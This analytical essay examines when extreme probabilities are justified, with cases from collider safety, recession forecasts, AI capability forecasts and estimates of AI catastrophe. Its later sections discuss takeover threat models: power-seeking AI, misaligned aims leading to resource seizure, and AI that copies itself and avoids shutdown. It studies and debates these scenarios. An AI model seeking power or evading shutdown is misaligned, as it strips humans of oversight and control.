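Errors in reasoning matter much less for moderate forecasts. If a model gives the favourite a 60 percent chance of winning, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model is worthless and the contest is really even, the favourite's chance falls only to 59.5 percent.

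Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were 1 percent, the total would be about one in 100,000. Refining the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change either total.

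A flaw in the reasoning could also mean that the true probability is lower than the published one. Ord and colleagues accept this for forecasts in general, but almost any probability is higher than one in a billion, so doubt about a one-in-a-billion forecast nearly always raises the estimate. Doubt about a forecast of 99.9 percent nearly always lowers the estimate, since almost any probability is below 99.9 percent.

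They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that the answer is one in a million. The total is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often arguments contain errors

Ord and colleagues start with retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers, as evidence of how often arguments are unsound. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found that medical journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many papers with serious errors stay in print, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum for the rate of serious error, though they note that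 the hard sciences may be less prone to error.

People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic when lives depend on it. In studies of hospital drug charts, roughly 1 to 2 percent of doses were wrong. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggest that each simple calculation has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake. They also cite a study that found errors in roughly 11 percent of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and audits that found errors in around 88 percent of the working spreadsheets they examined.

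Those last two figures are much too high to use as estimates of argument error. Most of the mistakes in the journals were rounding or copying errors, which rarely overturn a conclusion. In the formula, an argument is unsound only if it has a flaw large enough to make the published probability unreliable.

Ord and colleagues calculate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying the chances that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. If these chances are 99.9, 98 and 99 percent, the argument has a 96.9 percent chance of being sound, and the model is the largest source of doubt.

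The reasoning behind a forecast can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

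### Colliders and the end of the world

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists considered whether it could create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues used a version of this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

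The physicists' argument has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

The safety case did contain a mistake, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom described in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe, because even if they often destroyed planets, everyone alive would be on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion that the risk was tiny held even though the argument for it was flawed. Because a conclusion can be right when its argument is unsound, the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk in that case.

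The Large Hadron Collider raised a different worry, that it might create a dangerous black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments in 2008. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they should keep their electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, the ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would show that these black holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

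Ord and colleagues praised this approach but didn't think it settled the matter. For example, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety report is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

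A flaw in the safety report would remove a reason to think the collider is safe, but it wouldn't be evidence of danger. For the Earth to be destroyed, black holes would have to form, last, stay inside the planet and grow quickly. If each of these had a one in ten chance even with the report flawed, which is also a guess, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 10,000, well within the limit.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke at Oxford of a probability of disaster below $10^{-40}$. The paper objects that an error in the estimate would be far more likely than that. A physicist who is certain of the calculation but sees a one in a million chance that some basic assumption is wrong has no grounds for putting the probability of disaster much below one in a million, unless disaster would also be very unlikely if the assumption were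 wrong.

### Inside and outside an argument

Alexander made a similar argument for a general audience in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. He calls this the model's internal confidence. A reader's external confidence should be much lower, because more than one time in a billion, a programmer will introduce a bug that ruins the result, or someone at the website will swap the candidates' names.

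Information moves people away from what they would otherwise believe, so the weaker it is, the closer they should stay to that belief. If a hallucinating stranger says an angel promised that the incumbent has a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, nobody adopts that figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

If someone trusts an argument at 99 percent and would keep their earlier estimate if it failed, the argument can reduce their probability by at most a factor of 100, however small a probability the argument implies. Alexander was replying to people who had used evidence from cosmic rays to put the chance of an LHC disaster at figures such as 1 in $10^{25}$.

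Alexander's most extreme example comes from a creationist text that put the odds that God designed the living cell at $10^{4,478,296}$ to 1. The arithmetic may well be correct, but it gives the chance that all the parts of a cell come together at random at once. To conclude that God designed the cell, the writer also needed to be certain that life could not have begun any other way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had earlier argued against claiming infinite certainty about anything, even that 2 + 2 = 4. He said that someone who is 99.99 percent sure should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thought this might be possible for statements as certain as 2 + 2 = 4 but doubted it for statements like "53 is a prime number". At 99.9999 percent, the person would have to make a million statements, which would take nearly a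 year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

### The certain recession of 2023

In October 2022, the economists Anna Wong and Eliza Winger of Bloomberg Economics used a model with 13 economic and financial indicators to forecast a 100 percent chance of a US recession within 12 months, up from 65 percent in the model's previous update (ThinkAdvisor, *Forecast for Recession Within Year Hits 100%*, 17 October 2022). BNN Bloomberg reported the forecast alongside a separate survey of 42 economists, which put the chance at 60 percent.

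No recession came. The economy grew in 2023 and unemployment stayed low (Axios, *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy*, 2023). The official list of US recessions, kept by the research organisation NBER, has none after the one from February to April 2020. A single failure refutes a forecast of 100 percent, unless that figure was rounded up.

There have been too few recessions to justify 99 percent confidence in a recession forecast. NBER lists 12 that began between 1948 and 2020. Suppose a set of warning signs had preceded all 12 and had never given a false alarm. By the exact form of the rule of three, their true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 13 indicators and only 12 recessions, it is also easy to find a combination that fits the past but won't work in the future.

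The Conference Board, a business research group, published *US recession probability reaches 96 percent heading into Q4* (2022) less than three weeks before Bloomberg's forecast. The two forecasts added little support to each other because, as Wong said on the Odd Lots podcast episode *This Is Why We Didn't Have a Recession in 2023* (2023), many of their indicators overlapped. She said that any model using consumer or business sentiment and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates would have given a high probability of recession.

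Wong's team also consulted other kinds of models, including one that mimics the Federal Reserve's own, and forecast a recession only when the approaches agreed. All of them relied on how past rises in interest rates had affected the economy. Wong later suggested that credit had held up because companies had locked in low rates and many households had paid down debt during the pandemic. At least one model gave a different result at the time. The Business Standard's *There's a 98% chance of a global recession, research firm warns* notes that Ned Davis Research, the firm in the headline, had a separate model for the United States that was "still at rock-bottom levels".

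The formula would have given a more cautious forecast. Suppose a reader in October 2022 thought there was a 20 percent chance that Bloomberg's model was worthless, and in that case would have relied on the survey's 60 percent. The formula would have given that reader a 92 percent chance of a recession. There were twelve recessions in the 75 years from 1948 to 2022, a base rate of about 16 percent a year. Using that rate instead of the survey's figure would have given 83 percent.

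### Extreme probabilities that hold up

Argument error doesn't undermine every extreme probability. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and there is a 1 percent chance that the buyer has misunderstood the lottery. Even if the lottery is rigged, for example, the buyer has no reason to think it is rigged in favour of this ticket, so the chance of winning is still about 1 in 100 million. Alexander makes this exception himself, with a joking qualification. If there is more than a one in a billion chance that a lottery commissioner declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways, that possibility accounts for most of the chance of "winning" a lottery with a billion players.

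Long records also justify very small probabilities. If 1 in 1,000 people of a certain age dies each year, the chance that a randomly chosen one dies in any given second is about 1 in 32 billion. Calculating this requires only a count of many deaths and the assumption that they are spread evenly over the year, not a theory of why people die.

Yudkowsky's test of 10,000 statements makes simple arithmetic look less certain than it is. Someone can confirm that 53 is prime by checking that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, because any composite number below 64 has a prime factor below 8. They can then be more than 99.99 percent sure, even though they would make careless mistakes in a list of 10,000 such claims. In a story by Peter de Blanc that Alexander mentions, a man agrees to pay $100 if 7 turns out not to be prime, then accepts the same bet on a series of other numbers. He correctly turns down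 27, 33, 39 and 49, but then accepts 51, which is 3 times 17. His mistake about 51 is no reason to doubt that 7 is prime.

Ordinary evidence can also be very strong. *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of hearing someone's name, which can shift the odds by a factor of 20 million. The chance that a stranger has a particular full name may be one in many millions, but after an introduction most people would bet at better than even odds that the name they heard is right. *Weak evidence is common* replies that this holds for questions where sources are mostly honest and the starting probability is tiny. The evidence then raises the probability enormously, but perhaps only to 95 or 99 percent, because people sometimes give false names.

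#### Why a fixed ceiling fails

Some forecasts should be stated with more than 99 percent confidence, even though people do badly at 99 percent. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner, for example, a forecaster who is never more than 99 percent sure must give every ticket at least a 1 percent chance of winning. Those chances add up to at least 1,000 percent, when they should add up to 100.

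A higher ceiling has the same problem. AGB, a contributor to an online forum on effective altruism, considers the chance that humanity will survive for a billion years. That chance is the product of a million probabilities, one for surviving each successive thousand years given survival until then. If none of them may exceed 99.99 percent, the product is less than 1 in $10^{43}$, which is far more extreme than the rule allows. Avoiding that result requires setting some of the thousand-year probabilities above the ceiling.

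Another contributor replied that writing a claim as a long conjunction doesn't justify an extreme probability unless its parts are independent. For example, human extinction next year can be written as a conjunction of billions of deaths, but a single disaster could cause them all.

AGB's simplest example is a fair coin, which has about a one in a billion chance of landing heads 30 times in a row. Max Daniel replied that the chance of bias matters far more for a real coin from someone's pocket. If one in 100,000 such coins has two heads, the chance of 30 heads is about 1 in 100,000. The chance of one particular mixed sequence of 30 heads and tails stays at about one in a billion, because a two-headed coin can't produce it. A combination of many details is therefore safely improbable when no single cause would produce them all.

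#### Doubt needs reasons too

*Advancing Certainty* (2010), by a LessWrong user called komponisto, objects that the chance of a model being wrong is a probability like any other and needs evidence too. Yudkowsky had said that he couldn't make a million statements as reliable as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, but admitted that a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying it would alarm him much more. komponisto would resolve the conflict by trusting the physics. Because scientists know why Kelvin was wrong, they can avoid his mistake, so his failure is no longer a good guide to how often they will fail.

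komponisto is right that a vague sense of unease isn't a reason to turn one in a billion into one in a thousand. But retraction rates and counts of failed forecasts are evidence. Correcting known mistakes makes the next argument more reliable, though by an unknown amount, and experts missed the flaw in the New York collider's safety case for five years.

When a forecaster has a long record, the miss rate already includes errors in the reasoning, so they don't need to be estimated separately. Football teams that reached a 99 percent chance of winning on ESPN lost 1.1 percentage points more often than forecast. That gap is a rough estimate of the risk from faults in the model, though luck may account for some of it. A new collider has no such record, so any figure for the risk if the argument is flawed is partly a guess, and a range, as in the table above, is more honest than a single number.

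### Testing an extreme probability

The most useful test of a near-certain forecast is to ask how likely the event would be if the reasoning behind the forecast were worthless. A lottery ticket would still be about as likely to lose. A recession in a given year would have a probability of about 16 percent, so a 99.9 percent forecast of one depends almost entirely on the model. That forecast is justified only if the model is worthless less than about once in 840 times, even if it is always right otherwise. No recession model has a record that could show that it fails so rarely.

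The forecast should also rest on enough separate cases, which for 99.9 percent means about 3,000 without a failure. Death records easily provide that many, but 12 recessions are far too few. When an event is too rare to provide enough cases, Ord and colleagues suggest checking the model against smaller, more common events. For example, a model that estimates a catastrophic flood happens once in 10,000 years should at least predict ordinary floods correctly. Passing that check doesn't prove the model is right about the rare event, since the rainfall forecasts that Allen and colleagues studied looked reliable overall but were unreliable for heavy rain.

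Independent arguments for a forecast greatly reduce the chance that its reasoning is wrong. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound and their flaws are unrelated, both fail once in a million times. If a tenth of each argument's risk comes from a shared assumption, both fail about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" that tries to prove the danger is real against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they give no measurements to support this.

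Working out what else an extreme forecast implies can reveal an error on the day the forecast comes out. In October 2022, Bloomberg's model gave a 100 percent chance of a recession within 12 months, 73 percent within 11 months and 25 percent within 10. Taken literally, these figures mean that if the economy got through 11 months without a recession, which had a 27 percent chance, one was certain to begin in the twelfth. Nothing that anyone could measure at the time could have justified that certainty.

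## Near-certain claims about AI progress and AI catastrophe

Some near-certain claims about AI concern what it will be able to do by a certain date, and some of these can now be checked because their dates have passed. Others concern whether AI will destroy humanity, and none of these has been resolved. If a forecast that humanity will survive turned out to be wrong, there might be nobody left to record the error.

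### Forecasts of what AI would achieve

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on these threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later worked in mixed teams. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

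By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
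| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters had been about 98 percent sure of something that turned out to be false. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would make them 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence. But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is probably closer to 2 or 4.

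Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the short-run questions as a whole, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Low-probability forecasts in the tournament were therefore often right, so the Olympiad result alone can't show how often such forecasts are wrong.

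In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they too underestimated progress on both, and did so again in a second contest for 2023. They expected the best MATH score to be about 13 percent by mid-2022, but it was about 50 percent.

The most extreme miss on record came from Anthropic's AI model Claude. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and had added that any figure above 0.5 percent would be badly miscalibrated.

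Just before the announcement, the median Metaculus forecast for a solution was 2035. If the chance were the same every day, that median would imply about a 0.9 percent chance in any 40 days, about 18 times Claude's 0.05 percent. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's worst mistake was to ignore what it could infer from the question. People seldom ask about a 40-day window for a problem that old unless they have heard something. The example became known only because the forecast failed, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude's 0.05 percent forecasts come true.

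Some near-certain forecasts of slow progress held up. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, set a deadline of July 2025. The community put the chance at 1 percent, and no AI system met the deadline. A few months later, experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of the Institute's regular survey, gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2027. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

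#### Forecasts that expected too much

Confident forecasts of fast AI progress have failed since at least the 1960s, though few came with a probability. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Radiologists were still reading the scans in 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

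These statements sound like claims of 95 or 99 percent confidence, but they give no probability, so nobody can calculate a miss rate. They also come from people who were selling, promoting or inventing the technology, whereas the superforecasters had no such stake.

Recent numerical forecasts about AI have been both too low and too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results for 2025 with the median forecasts of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. The forecasts were too low for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (62 percent forecast, 82 percent actual), and for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual). They were too high for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks (88 percent forecast, 80.9 percent actual), and for the share of Americans who named technology as the country's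 most important problem (2 percent forecast, about 0.6 percent actual). None of these forecasts was near-certain, but they show that people who expect rapid progress can still underestimate it.

Some very confident claims about fast AI progress will be tested soon. In September 2025 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that AI would take 99 percent of jobs within five years (Burleigh 2025, *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over*). That forecast can be checked in September 2030.

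Forecasts resolved since 2021 have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it, especially in mathematics. Low probabilities for an AI achievement "by next year" have been riskier than low probabilities for most political or economic events. But one trend produced most of the surprises, so the effective sample size is small, and the same forecasters could overestimate AI if progress slows. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson recalls being asked, the night before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things anymore.

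### Who is nearly certain about catastrophe

People in the field call their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe their "p(doom)". They disagree about what counts as doom, which can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control over the future.

Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is the best-known near-certain forecast of AI catastrophe. In June 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman said Yampolskiy put the chance at 99.99 percent "and many more nines" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Business Insider reported the same interview as 99.9 percent. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked whether 99.99 percent was the right figure for extinction within a hundred years, and Yampolskiy replied, "Keep adding nines." The two published figures imply survival chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, a tenfold difference,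 but people quote them as though they were the same opinion.

On The Great Simplification in September 2026, Yampolskiy stated his claim conditionally: "If we build general superintelligence, we would not be able to control it." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone can be nearly certain of a conditional claim and still put the overall risk much lower. A person who is 99 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that anyone builds it, has a p(doom) of about 59 percent.

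Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the most prominent sceptic. He told the BBC in June 2023 that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous" (Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*), and in 2024 he called such fears "complete B.S." (PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*). None of these remarks amounts to a probability of zero. A commenter in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* points out that what LeCun called "utterly impossible" was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent. LeCun has said that any figure is a wild guess, though he thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

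| Source of estimate | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Extinction from AI within 100 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Musk | about 20% | His own p(doom) |
| Hinton | 10–20% | His own p(doom) |
| AI researchers, median in 2023 survey | 5% | Extinction or similar permanent loss of power |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, median | 3% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
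| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, median | 0.38% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, which in 2023 questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median for AI causing extinction or a similar loss of power was 5 percent, but another group of respondents gave a median of 10 percent when the question specified that the cause would be a human inability to control AI. The second outcome can't be more probable, because it is only one way for the first to happen. The medians suggest that many respondents were choosing a round number rather than reporting a settled belief.

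*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about AI risk. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may study them more. In the Epoch AI survey, three-quarters of forecasters gave more than a 10 percent chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from very capable AI, but the organisers had recruited them mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on X.

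### Testing the case for near-certain doom

Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In his view, the system would have to avoid any fatal mistake for a century or more while improving itself and dealing with hostile people. A company can recover from an ordinary computer break-in by resetting its passwords, but humanity could not recover from a fatal mistake by a superintelligence.

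Small risks add up over long periods. With a constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over a century is 63 percent. To reach 99.99 percent in a century, however, the yearly risk has to stay at 8.8 percent. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years as engineers learn, the total never exceeds about 18 percent. The argument therefore depends on the risk staying high, and the need for perpetual safety doesn't establish that it will. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because of a law that has survived many experiments, but no comparable law rules out controlling a more intelligent system.

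Fridman objected that getting a model to do something its developers didn't intend is far from getting it to kill billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage from a failure grows with a system's power, so today's failures are small only because today's systems are weak. That is a good reason to expect more serious accidents, but it doesn't show that each one would kill everyone.

Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict what a smarter system will do, just as squirrels couldn't imagine the ways humans might kill them. This can seem inconsistent with a 99.99 percent forecast, but the usual answer is that a chess novice can't predict a champion's moves but can confidently predict who will win. That comparison applies only if the machine's aims would conflict with human survival, which needs a separate argument.

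Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't simply specify what a modern AI system will want, because they train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. In their view, a superintelligent system with slightly wrong aims would have reasons to take resources that people need, and people might not survive the first serious failure. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses whether anyone can predict the behaviour of systems trained this way.

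The argument that AI systems could have the wrong aims gives a serious reason for concern, but near certainty of catastrophe also requires that training methods won't improve enough, that tests won't reveal the problem in weaker systems, and that no mixture of imperfect aims would leave people alive. Each of these is an open research question.

Yampolskiy told the host of Digital Disruption that his p(doom) is 99.99 percent rather than 100 because "I could be wrong". He also allowed a tiny chance that people would decide to develop only narrow tools. Both possibilities have to fit into the remaining 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that his argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 20 percent in that case, the argument-error formula gives a p(doom) of about 96 percent, which makes survival about 400 times as likely as he says. The Forecasting Research Institute's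 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. Someone who accepts that figure can't also give a 99.99 percent chance that such AI will kill everyone by then. The survey came before that autumn's results in mathematics, and the experts might now give a higher figure, but even 99 percent would be too low to support Yampolskiy's forecast.

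### Testing the case for almost no risk

LeCun and other sceptics argue that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that engineers will choose their machines' goals, and that they will fix faults gradually, as they did with jet engines. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, used to rely on a similar argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls telling Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everybody. He now classes his earlier arguments as first-layer objections, which people in the field have had answers to for years, and remains very uncertain about the risk.

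The standard reply to the objection that machines don't want anything is that a machine doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal. A chess program has no desire to win, but it still takes its opponent's queen. Whether AI can be made safe through gradual repair is harder to settle. Engineers made jet engines safe by studying crashes, and this method works for AI if small failures come first. Axios notes that there are already examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. These examples give engineers faults to study, but they also show that engineers don't fully choose how their machines behave.

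*On Overconfidence* (Alexander, 2015) argues against putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at about one in a million. In laboratory studies, people who claimed that much certainty were wrong far more often than that. By the rule of three, showing such reliability would take about three million equally hard judgments without a mistake, and nobody has a record like that on questions about future technology.

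Many specific scenarios, such as an AI killing everyone with a particular virus on a particular day, have a probability far below one in a million because each is only one of a great many possibilities. But the sceptic's claim covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe over a century. To justify such a low figure, the sceptic needs positive reasons, such as a demonstration that machines can't become more capable than people or that control methods will work. The recent mathematical results have weakened the first reason, and nobody has yet demonstrated the second.

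A sceptic who changes their mind about AI's abilities may still think catastrophe unlikely. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups. The "concerned" group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the "sceptical" group gave 0.12 percent. If the sceptics' figure included a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would exist by then, learning that it certainly would exist should raise their figure only to 1.2 percent. The rest of the disagreement would then have to come from what the groups expect superintelligence to do.

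The study's participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and would change the two groups' beliefs the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 40 and 30 percent for severe harm to humanity from AI. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the harm might come.

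### Chains of conditions

Some people try to calculate the probability instead of relying on a gut feeling. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, splits the question into six steps and gives each one a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
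| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes it easy to see where people disagree, but it also tends to produce a small total. If each of the six steps had a probability of 80 percent, the total would be 26 percent, and at 95 percent it would be 74 percent. Few people like to assign 95 percent to anything uncertain, so a long enough list of steps will make almost any outcome look improbable.

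In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, Trump's overall chance was about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who make it forget that passing the early stages is evidence about the later ones, avoid giving any stage a probability near 100 percent, and leave out routes that skip a stage.

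The first of these errors can be large. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage 90 percent of the time, and an 80 percent chance that the candidate is weak and passes each stage 40 percent of the time. The chance of passing the first stage is 50 percent. The chance of passing all six is 11 percent, seven times the 1.6 percent we get by multiplying 50 percent by itself six times. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, so his method allows for this in principle. In practice, it is hard to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened and judge the fifth as someone living there would.

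Multiplying a chain of claims can also overstate a risk. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forum post, multiplies the probabilities of 11 claims to get 42.22 percent, then lowers this to 17.42 percent to allow for other people's views. If the first figure is a plain product, the claims average about 92 percent each. Lowering every claim by five points would cut the product to 23 percent, while raising them by the same amount would increase it to 75 percent. Most of the increase since the author's previous estimate came from a new way of combining the numbers, and only a little came from new evidence.

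#### Many routes to one outcome

A chain describes a single route, but a catastrophe could happen by several. Gowers mentions a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that sorts the ways AI might kill everyone into classes, with example scenarios for each. If there were five independent routes with a 5 percent chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 23 percent, but an analyst who examined only one of them would report 5 percent.

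Yampolskiy's "keep adding nines" is an extreme version of the same argument. He told Digital Disruption that he adds a nine whenever he meets someone who has a different p(doom) for reasons independent of his own. But a new route to catastrophe justifies another nine only if it eliminates 90 percent of the remaining chance of survival. A route with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would raise a p(doom) of 99.99 percent only to 99.991 percent.

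The routes to catastrophe also share conditions. All those involving a superintelligence require somebody to build it, and most require control methods to fail. If there is a 5 percent chance that governments permanently ban superintelligence, the combined probability of these routes can't exceed 95 percent, however many there are. Safeguards may also fail together, since a single clever system might defeat all of them at once.

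### What the calibration record can say

The argument from calibration counts against both very high and very low estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Tetlock's experts were often wrong about outcomes they called certain or impossible, and neither Yampolskiy nor LeCun has had the quick feedback on many similar questions that well-calibrated forecasters usually get. On this view, nobody has shown that they can reliably give probabilities as extreme as 99.99 percent or one in a million on such a subject.

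A common reply is that these records come from the wrong reference class. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that the clear-cut terms of tournament questions don't reflect how messy real situations are. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The tournament data support this caution. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

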